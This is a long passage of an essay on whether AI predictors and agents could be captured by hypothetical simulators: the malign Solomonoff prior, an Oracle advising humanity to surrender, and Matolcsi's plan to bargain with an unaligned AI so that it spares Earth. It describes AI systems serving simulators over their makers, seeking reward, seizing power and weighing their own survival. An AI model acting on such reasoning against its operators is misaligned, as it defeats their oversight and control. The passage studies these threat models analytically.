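Schwarz is nevertheless moderately confident that he is not in a simulation. In another 2026 post, he argues that simulation scenarios are less probable than others before we consider any evidence, and that evidence like his is more likely outside a simulation than inside one. The second premise does not help the Oracle much, since anyone trying to capture it will reproduce its evidence exactly. The first might help, because the calculation with a million simulations assumed that they exist, and the Oracle may doubt that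 anyone runs them.

Suppose the Oracle thinks there is only a 1% chance that anyone runs the simulations. If it follows SSA and counts only Oracles with its own evidence, its probability of being simulated is also about 1%. It predicts a 94% chance of approval after war and an 11% chance after giving in, and gives the right advice. If it follows SIA, it multiplies the probability of the world with simulations by about a million, becomes 99.99% sure that it is simulated, and gives the wrong advice. It would give this wrong advice even if it thought the chance that anyone ran the simulations was one in a million. A low starting probability therefore protects the Oracle only if it applies to the Oracle's own situation, as Schwarz's does to his, not just to the existence of simulators.

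The Oracle also has to know what the simulators want. One reader of Matolcsi's essay objected that the simulators are just as likely to want the opposite. For example, humanity might have won the war and now be running its own simulations to push the Oracle the other way. Another reader argued that the simulation hypothesis is compatible with any observation, so we can't learn anything from it about the simulators' values. Matolcsi has little confidence in the Oracle's particular conclusion about the aliens. But he expects that a superintelligence with enough computing power to simulate evolving civilisations would learn something about what simulators tend to want, and he thinks any information at all is enough.

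The numbers partly support him. If 500,001 simulations reward giving in and 499,999 reward war, the surplus of two outweighs the one real case, and the Oracle favours giving in. But its forecasts for both choices would be almost exactly 50%, and people who expected a clear answer would notice that something was wrong. The simulators could mislead them convincingly only if most of them wanted the same thing.

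Matolcsi suggests that the simulators might all want humanity to hand over power to an AI that estimates the values of all possible simulators and serves them. Xu offers two other reasons why their influence might not cancel out. First, weight falls so quickly with program length that one simple universe may dominate a given decision. Second, if a hundred civilisations have equal influence and conflicting aims, each could act with a probability of 1% and gain a hundredth of the prize on average. This requires them to coordinate without communicating, which Wyeth considers an obstacle because civilisations in computable universes can't compute the universal distribution and so may find it hard to reason about each other.

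### Adding up the bits

Xu estimates the length of a program for a universe with intelligent life by using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. In a suitable programming language, the rule takes as little as 6 bytes. Xu guesses that a starting pattern from which intelligent life would evolve takes another 8, and an instruction for reading out data another 2, for a total of 16 bytes. Xu considers anything from 10 to 1,000 reasonable. Xu thinks it takes at least a million bytes to specify the situation of someone using a particular version of the prior for an important decision, which is far more than a program for a universe full of manipulators would need.

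Xu also says the manipulators have an advantage because they can concentrate on the users who matter to them. Perhaps only one universe in a million, or in a billion, uses a version of the prior that favours theirs, and only one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring the rest gives the manipulators an advantage of 30 to 40 bits. But the range from 10 to 1,000 bytes is 7,920 bits wide, or a factor of about 10²³⁸⁴ in weight. With this much uncertainty about one part of the comparison, we can infer little from a 40-bit advantage about which program is shorter.

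The manipulators also have to write their message where the program will read it. A simple program might start reading a cell at the beginning, long before anyone evolved to control it. Xu, following Christiano, replies that the direct program has a similar problem, since the woman's keyboard is not in a simple place and she starts typing billions of years after the universe begins. The manipulators can at least choose convenient places and write in many of them at once.

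In the 2022 post *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal*, Charlie Steiner expected the calculation to show that the prior was mostly harmless, but was surprised by the result. Steiner estimates that both kinds of program need about the same number of bits to specify the universe and the rules for reading data, and that they differ mainly in the bits needed to pick out the user. The direct program has to pick one person out of everyone like them in every quantum branch, while the manipulators' program only has to pick one out of the people who use the Solomonoff prior. That would take very few bits if only one person in our universe ever used it. The first person to use it for a crucial decision would therefore be in the most danger, and the manipulators' advantage would disappear if everyone used it all the time.

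One defence of Solomonoff prediction is that enough data corrects for a bad choice of programming language. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) shows that this defence conflicts with another, which is that the prior can be approximated even though nobody can compute it. Different versions of the prior converge as data come in, but their computable approximations do not always converge. So even a lot of data may not correct for a bad choice of language in a predictor that somebody could build.

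Wyeth no longer sees an obvious logical error in Christiano's argument, but still guesses that the prior is not malign in practice, because the argument depends on many conditions. Adversaria's laws must be simple, and life must evolve there fairly quickly, since it may take many bits to specify a very late time. Its inhabitants need enormous computing power and a strong desire to influence universes they will never visit. Predictoria must be computable and able to reason about Adversaria. Every important decision that passes without an intervention is also evidence against the argument. Dai replies that the simulators can abandon each simulation after they intervene and start a new one from the latest undisturbed state. Wyeth thinks Predictoria would eventually learn that nobody was going to intervene, but concedes that this could take many years.

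### Whether anyone would build such a predictor

In the discussion of his essay, Matolcsi agreed with a reader who doubted that training would produce an Oracle like his. Training reinforces behaviour that has earned rewards, and devotion to a hypothetical god earns none. Matolcsi calls the Oracle mostly a fun thought experiment and doesn't expect it to matter much in the near term. Steiner thinks the Solomonoff version matters even less, because the approximations people use can't simulate whole universes and so contain no manipulators.

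A reviewer of Xu's post disagrees, and thinks the problem could affect any sufficiently powerful AI that explains its own observations directly. Like the Oracle, such an AI can reason about what Adversaria's inhabitants would do without simulating Adversaria. In the reviewer's illustration, wizards summon a being of godlike intelligence to save their world. The being soon understands the world's laws, but those laws don't explain why it is this being and not a milkmaid or a patch of sea. It concludes that simulators are generating its point of view, works out what they probably want, and starts serving them instead of the wizards. According to the reviewer, this requires only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to one's own observations, and enough intelligence to work out which civilisations are likely to exist. Any powerful learning system needs the first.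 Xu notes that Christiano applies roughly the same argument to neural networks.

A good record would not prove that a predictor was safe. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one reader pointed out that Solomonoff prediction can make only a limited number of mistakes. If the shortest correct program is 1,000 bits long, the predictor's total loss exceeds that program's by at most 1,000 bits. Giving a probability of one in a thousand to something that then happens adds about 10 bits to the loss, so the limit still allows about 100 mistakes of that size. Another reader replied that the limit does not restrict when the mistakes occur. A manipulator can predict everything else correctly and save its mistakes for the decisions it cares about.

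Someone who replied to the reviewer could hardly imagine being more than 95% confident in any argument of this sort, however coherent it seemed. A cautious AI might have the same doubts, but the Oracle in the numerical example needs only 46% confidence that it is in a simulation to tell humanity to give in.

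## Which stances leave an AI indifferent to simulations

The Oracle was easy to capture because it tried to predict what it would see. An AI with a different aim may need much more persuading, or may ignore simulators entirely.

Suppose the dam program can save the town below the real dam by opening the gates, and that this is worth 10¹² units on whatever scale the designers chose. Some outsiders want the gates shut, so they run a million copies of the program. They could do this in two ways. In the low-resource version, each simulation lasts a few seconds. A copy that shuts its gates sees a dry town and a high score, and something pleasant worth 1 unit happens inside the simulation. A copy that opens them sees a flood and a low score. In the high-resource version, the outsiders also build flood defences in their own world for each copy that shuts its gates, and each set of defences is worth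 10 million units. Assume for now that all the copies have equal measure and that the program knows about the arrangement.

The program is as easy to capture as the Oracle if it only forecasts what it will observe and its operators choose the option with the better forecast. If the real town has a 99% chance of staying dry with the gates open and a 1% chance with them shut, a single simulation is enough to make shutting them look better, by 50.5% to 49.5%. The flood defences make no difference, because no copy will ever observe them.

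A program that maximises its reward wherever it is is in nearly the same position. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the real operators give 1 for opening the gates, and that the outsiders give 1 for shutting them. With N simulations, the program expects 1/(N + 1) from opening and N/(N + 1) from shutting, so two simulations are enough. If rewards have no upper limit, even a small chance of being simulated could be enough, because the outsiders can make the simulated reward as large as they like. The flood defences don't affect this program's choice either, so the outsiders would do better to spend the money on running obedient copies for longer, which lets those copies collect more reward.

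Developers might build a program like this without meaning to. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one behavior and that its users or developers favored another. Later versions more often did what the grader favored. The experiment did not involve copies or simulators, so it leaves open whether such a model would try to please a grader in a simulation it could only guess at. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that AIs that pursue things like reward or continued deployment often take so little to satisfy that other people or AIs could easily win them over. They might even respond to incentives from outsiders who never gain access to the AI project. A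 simulator's promise of reward would be an incentive of this kind.

### Weighing the simulators' offer

A program with impartial goals cares about the town, the simulated pleasures and the flood defences, wherever they are. If it weights its copies by influence, it adds up what all of them bring about. Let B be what is at stake in base reality, and let r be what the outsiders offer for each copy that yields. The copies choose alike, so

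V(yield) − V(refuse) = N × r − B

and the program yields only when N × r is greater than B. Here B is 10¹² and N is 10⁶, so r must exceed

10¹² / 10⁶ = 10⁶

The simulations that take few resources offer 1 unit each, or a million in total, and the program opens the gates. Those that take many resources offer 10⁷ each, or 10¹³ in total. The program then shuts the gates and lets the town flood, because by its own standards the defences do ten times as much good. So it resists simulations that take few resources, but it isn't indifferent to simulations in general.

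The number of copies matters only because it changes the total offered. One copy with an offer of 10¹³ would influence this program exactly as much as a million copies with offers of 10⁷ each. Outsiders who have computers but nothing worth giving away can capture the forecaster and the reward-maximiser, but they have very little to offer an agent that counts consequences.

More realistically, the program would not be certain that the outsiders exist and keep their promises. If it gives the two together a probability of q, it should yield only when q × N × r exceeds B. At 1%, r would have to exceed 10⁸, so the offer of 10⁷ would no longer be enough. Other simulators may also be offering rewards for open gates, and those offers count against yielding.

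This allows Pascal's mugging, since a stranger can name an r large enough to make up for any q. One reader of Matolcsi's essay on the Oracle argued that agents who take such claims seriously would not last long, because anyone could repeatedly demand $5 from them until they had nothing left. An influence-weighted agent therefore also needs a measure with a finite total.

Threats are another problem. In the formula, r is the difference between what the outsiders do if a copy yields and what they do if it refuses, so a threat to destroy 10 million units has the same effect as a promise to create them. An agent that chooses a whole policy can treat the two differently. If the outsiders can predict that it will ignore threats, they have no reason to make any, whereas ignoring offers would only lose it what was offered. But to tell a threat from an offer, the agent has to know what the outsiders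 would have done if they had never thought of influencing it.

It is hard to say whether real offers could ever be large enough. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi did not accept that we should act as if we were in base reality just because more depends on us there. He thought most of the expected value might come from simulators who gave us a tiny slice of a vastly bigger universe. Later that year, in the Oracle essay, he bet mostly as if he were in base reality. Both positions follow from the same inequality, with different guesses about r.

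### Answering only for the makers

A reader of the Oracle essay suggested giving an Oracle the goal of being accurate for its makers in the base universe, instead of being accurate wherever it is. It would then have no reason to care how its forecasts turned out in simulations. One can write its goal as a sum over all the places c where a copy of it makes a forecast:

score = Σ m(c) × k(c) × accuracy(c)

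where k(c) is 1 if the real makers will read the forecast and 0 otherwise. The million simulated copies drop out. In the dam case, this Oracle reports 99% for opening the gates and 1% for shutting them, in both versions, even if it is nearly certain that it is simulated. It ignores the offer of flood defences because the operators have asked only about their town, although they remain free to accept the offer themselves. (The same reader advised against building pure oracles at all, because their prophecies would be cynical and self-fulfilling.)

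k is hard to define. If the makers are defined as "whoever is typing the question", a simulator who types the question becomes one of them, as Yudkowsky warned. Adding details such as the engineers' names and the shape of the coastline doesn't help, because a good simulation will match them.

Another proposal on LessWrong is to tell the Oracle that it is the one in this box, at this time, and that it should act as if this were true even if it isn't. A commenter questioned what was special about "this box", since a distant superintelligence could have generated the Oracle's input and all its training data, in which case "this box" would refer to a simulated box. The proposal's defender suggested instead that the Oracle assign a prior of zero to worlds where another AI produces its observations, and consider only worlds with a whole galaxy of stars moving according to the laws of physics. This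 excludes most simulators, but not one powerful enough to simulate the entire reachable universe.

The designers would also have to build in this restriction before the Oracle started work. They can't put it in the question, because the simulators can put the same sentence in their own question and make the answer they want the most accurate one in the simulation. It is also hard to see how training could instil the restriction. As long as no simulator has interfered, an Oracle that predicts its own observations and an Oracle that answers for its makers give the same forecasts, so they get the same training scores.

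The makers may themselves be in a simulation. Suppose the outsiders simulate the operators and the town as well as the program. An Oracle that answers only for base reality will still report 99% and 1%, because its score excludes these operators. They will take its advice and open the gates, and the outsiders will flood their town.

A designer could try to protect them by counting whoever built each copy, real or simulated, as a maker. But then one detailed simulation shifts the forecasts to 49.5% and 50.5%, just as before. Simulating a town takes more computation than simulating a few seconds of sensor readings, but simulators who stood to gain a universe could easily do it. Weighting each town by its stakes would help, but it would turn the Oracle into an influence-weighted agent, with all the questions about r. The Oracle could also report two forecasts, one for operators in base reality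 and one for simulated operators, and let the people who asked decide how to combine them.

Matolcsi handles everyday questions much as the makers'-world Oracle does. According to *Probabilities are not the right concept*, his probability of rain is the odds at which he would bet if he assumed that he was outside a simulation and that the world was purely material. This works well for deciding whether to take an umbrella, but not for questions that challenge the assumption. He can't give a straightforward probability that Jesus rose from the dead, because adding "assuming a materialistic universe" would defeat the purpose of asking. Likewise, if makers asked their Oracle whether they lived in a simulation, its answer would only repeat what they had told it to assume.

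### Giving simulated copies no weight

A designer who wants a program that acts on its own, and not just an Oracle, could have it give simulations zero weight, but the effect depends on what that weight applies to. If the program places no value on what happens inside simulations, it will turn down the simulated pleasures. It would still accept the offer of flood defences, because they stand in the outsiders' own world, which may be base reality, and the simulated copies can bring them about by shutting their gates. To be indifferent to both offers, the program has to give no weight to the simulated copies themselves, so that nothing they bring about counts, wherever it happens.

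This kind of indifference puts an agent at a disadvantage, because people often simulate a program to decide how to treat it. Omega, for example, may simulate an agent to find out whether it would hand over $100. An agent that ignores the effects of its simulated runs considers only the $100 loss, refuses, and misses the average gain of $4,950. It will also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor works by simulation.

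Testers might welcome the same indifference. In a simulation that the program can't tell from the real dam, it will act exactly as it would there, without trying to make a good impression. But if it receives an input that could occur only in a simulation, such as a water level higher than the dam, all its options have a value of zero and it may do anything. The testers then learn nothing about how it would behave in reality, and the program has no reason to protect any conscious people in the simulation.

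Matolcsi's plan for testing young AIs also includes a way around an AI's zero weight on simulations. The plan normally uses computer simulations, but if those prove unconvincing, he would use physical planets surrounded by fake stars, where biological life would evolve and build an AI while tiny robots watched. Neither that AI nor its makers would be in a simulation. An agent that ignores only simulated copies would therefore have to count the copies there, and an Oracle that answers for makers in base reality would have to answer for these makers too.

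| What the AI does | Cheap simulations | Simulators who also pay in their own world | What changes its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts its own next observation | Favours shutting the gates | Favours shutting them; the payment is irrelevant | One simulation |
| Maximises reward wherever it is | Shuts the gates | Shuts them; the payment matters only if it buys reward | Two simulations, if rewards are capped |
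| Pursues impartial goals, weighted by influence | Opens the gates | Shuts them | A total offer above 10¹² |
| Answers only for its makers' world | Favours opening the gates | Favours opening them | A mistake about which world that is |
| Gives simulated copies no weight | Opens the gates | Opens them | Copies on physical planets |

### Tricks and fair deals

In the discussion of the Oracle essay, Matolcsi said that he would like to make deals with simulators, as long as humanity got a fair share. He therefore doesn't want complete protection from them, but he objects to being tricked, as the Oracle was. The inequality suggests how to distinguish a trade from a trick. An AI has made a trade if it yields because N × r is larger than B, since yielding then serves its goals better, but it has been tricked if it yields when N × r is smaller.

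His plan for saving humanity from a hostile AI relies on such a trade. He supposes that humans in some worlds build an AI that shares their values and go on to settle much of the universe. They would use a little of their wealth to simulate civilisations that are about to build powerful AI. When an AI takes over in one of these simulations, the humans would watch what it does. To pass their test, it must prevent other dangerous AIs, and then change its own code so that it will leave humans free on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it is clever enough to find out whether it is simulated, and trying to find out first counts as failing. An AI that passes would get ten planets in the real universe, while one that fails would get at most a computer to run on.

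Now suppose that an AI takes over in our world and wants only to make paperclips. Leaving Earth alone costs it one planet if it is in base reality and earns it ten if it is in one of the simulations. If q is its probability of being simulated by such humans, and base reality is the only alternative, it should spare Earth when

10 × q > 1 × (1 − q)

which is true for any q above 1/11, or about 9%. It can settle the rest of the universe afterwards, and will gradually become convinced that it was never in a simulation, but by then it has already changed its code.

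An AI that cares only about its own survival should be willing to give up more. Matolcsi would guarantee a simulated AI's survival if it handed over power to a successor that served humans and protected the AI. He would let it live with a probability of 50% if it merely spared Earth, and at most 25% if it harmed people unnecessarily. Suppose that in base reality the AI is certain to survive if it keeps power and has a 99% chance if it hands over. If q is the probability that it is simulated, handing over is better than merely sparing Earth when 0.5 × q is greater than 0.01 × (1 − q), so a q of 2% is enough. Matolcsi notes that this AI could instead conquer the universe, simulate its own youth many times and let every copy live, but he does not know how to reason about that strategy.

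None of this works on an AI that gives its simulated copies no weight, unless the tests use physical planets. Such an AI would turn Earth into paperclips without considering the offer. Full indifference is useful in an AI that already serves its makers, because it prevents outsiders from turning the AI against them, but in an AI that doesn't serve them, indifference removes one of the few reasons to spare anybody. Designers have to decide whether to make an AI indifferent before they know which kind they have built. Influence weighting is a compromise, but an AI that would spare Earth in exchange for ten planets might also destroy it if other simulators offered twenty.

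Matolcsi doesn't regard his plan as a reliable defence. An AI in a hurry might still kill a great many people while taking over, since the loss of a few planets matters less than the chance of being first. The plan also has a moral condition that everyone the simulators create must end up glad to have been created. He notices that this leaves a gap, because a hopelessly miserable AI could conclude that decent simulators would never have made it, and that it was therefore free to kill everyone.

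### Whether anyone would pay, and how much it would count

Wei Dai objected that nobody alive today can commit the people of a distant future to paying, just as an adult would ignore a childhood vow to spend all their money on comic books. Matolcsi replied that a rich adult probably would keep a childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of their money on action figures. Dai doubted that future people would feel they owed their former selves anything. Dai also thought a hundred-millionth might seem like more to them, because an extra planet would be worth as much to them as the first, whereas extra money matters less the richer someone is. Another commenter thought that a young AI would put the chance of payment at one half and still accept. The paperclip-maker's threshold would then rise from 9% to about 17%.

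The AI researcher Nate Soares, whose earlier post against such schemes had prompted Matolcsi's, questioned how much weight the worlds that reward the AI would have. The outcome may already be nearly fixed, so a 20% chance that humanity succeeds does not imply that it succeeds in 20% of the quantum branches that start from today. If success would take 75 lucky coincidences, each with even odds, the successful branches have about 2⁻⁷⁵ times the weight of the failed ones. An AI that weighted branches by the Born rule would then value a gift of 10²² stars from the winners at only about a quarter of a star.

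Matolcsi doesn't believe the chance is that small. He also sees no reason to calculate it from today, since the payment could come from any civilisation similar enough to ours, including branches that split from ours 200 years ago. Soares answered that including more rescuers would also mean many more failed civilisations to rescue. Matolcsi thinks only the ratio of successes to failures matters. He would also simulate some civilisations even less competent than ours, so that an AI with incompetent makers could not infer that nobody like them had ever succeeded.

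In the discussion of *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares also objected that the simulations and their number add nothing to the argument. He is right about the number for an influence-weighted AI, since only the total reward matters. Matolcsi agreed that a million rewards of ten planets should count the same as one reward of ten million planets. He prefers the million smaller rewards because the AI might not reason like an ideal agent and might be swayed by where it most probably is, as people often are. He also suspects that the winners would need simulations anyway to find out which AIs would have spared Earth.

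Another commenter pointed out that an AI that has wiped out humanity could run its own crude simulations, in which sparing humans brings no reward. Suppose that humans win in 1% of worlds and that every winner, human or AI, runs a million simulations. A simulated AI then has a 99% chance of being in a simulation run by an AI. This could defeat the plan if the young AI acts on its most probable location. It matters much less to an influence-weighted AI, because simulations without rewards add nothing to the case for or against sparing humans. As Matolcsi replied, the hostile AI would have to offer more than humanity does, and some humans would give up far more than one planet to save Earth.

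The objection from Solomonoff induction is that a simulated AI has less measure than a real one. One program that predicts the AI's observations computes the quantum multiverse and picks out the AI's place in it. Another computes the same multiverse but picks out a civilisation that has spread through space, and then a particular simulation inside it. The second program seems to need more bits. A defender of the plan replied that both programs have to specify a branch, a planet, a time and a place, and that it makes no difference whether the planet is Earth or a distant one with a computer on it.

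The critics then asked how the simulators would know which AI to simulate. If there are 2ᴺ plausible candidates, specifying a particular simulation takes another N bits. The defender thought that this cancels out, because the AI doesn't know which kinds of world are common in base reality either. Suppose that humans succeed in half of all worlds, and that each success leads to two simulations of an AI takeover. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so an AI that has just taken over should assign a probability of 2/3 to being simulated. Noticing that its makers have two eyes or that gravity has a certain strength shouldn't change this probability, because these facts are equally surprising in a simulation and in reality.

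A critic argued that simulators who invent plausible AIs will mostly invent ones that never arise in reality, and that to avoid this they would have to start their simulations from something like the Big Bang. The critic compared the problem to gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a box and has since spread out. Anyone can describe a plausible arrangement of the gas today, but almost none of those arrangements could have come from that corner. Neither side convinced the other. The defender offered a $100 bet, to be decided by judges, and an opponent accepted on the condition that they could agree on terms.

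Each extra bit needed to locate a simulation halves the value of what happens through it. An offer of ten planets for one can make up for about 3 extra bits, and an offer of ten million for one can make up for about 23. With 100 extra bits, the simulators would need to offer more than 10³⁰ planets for one.
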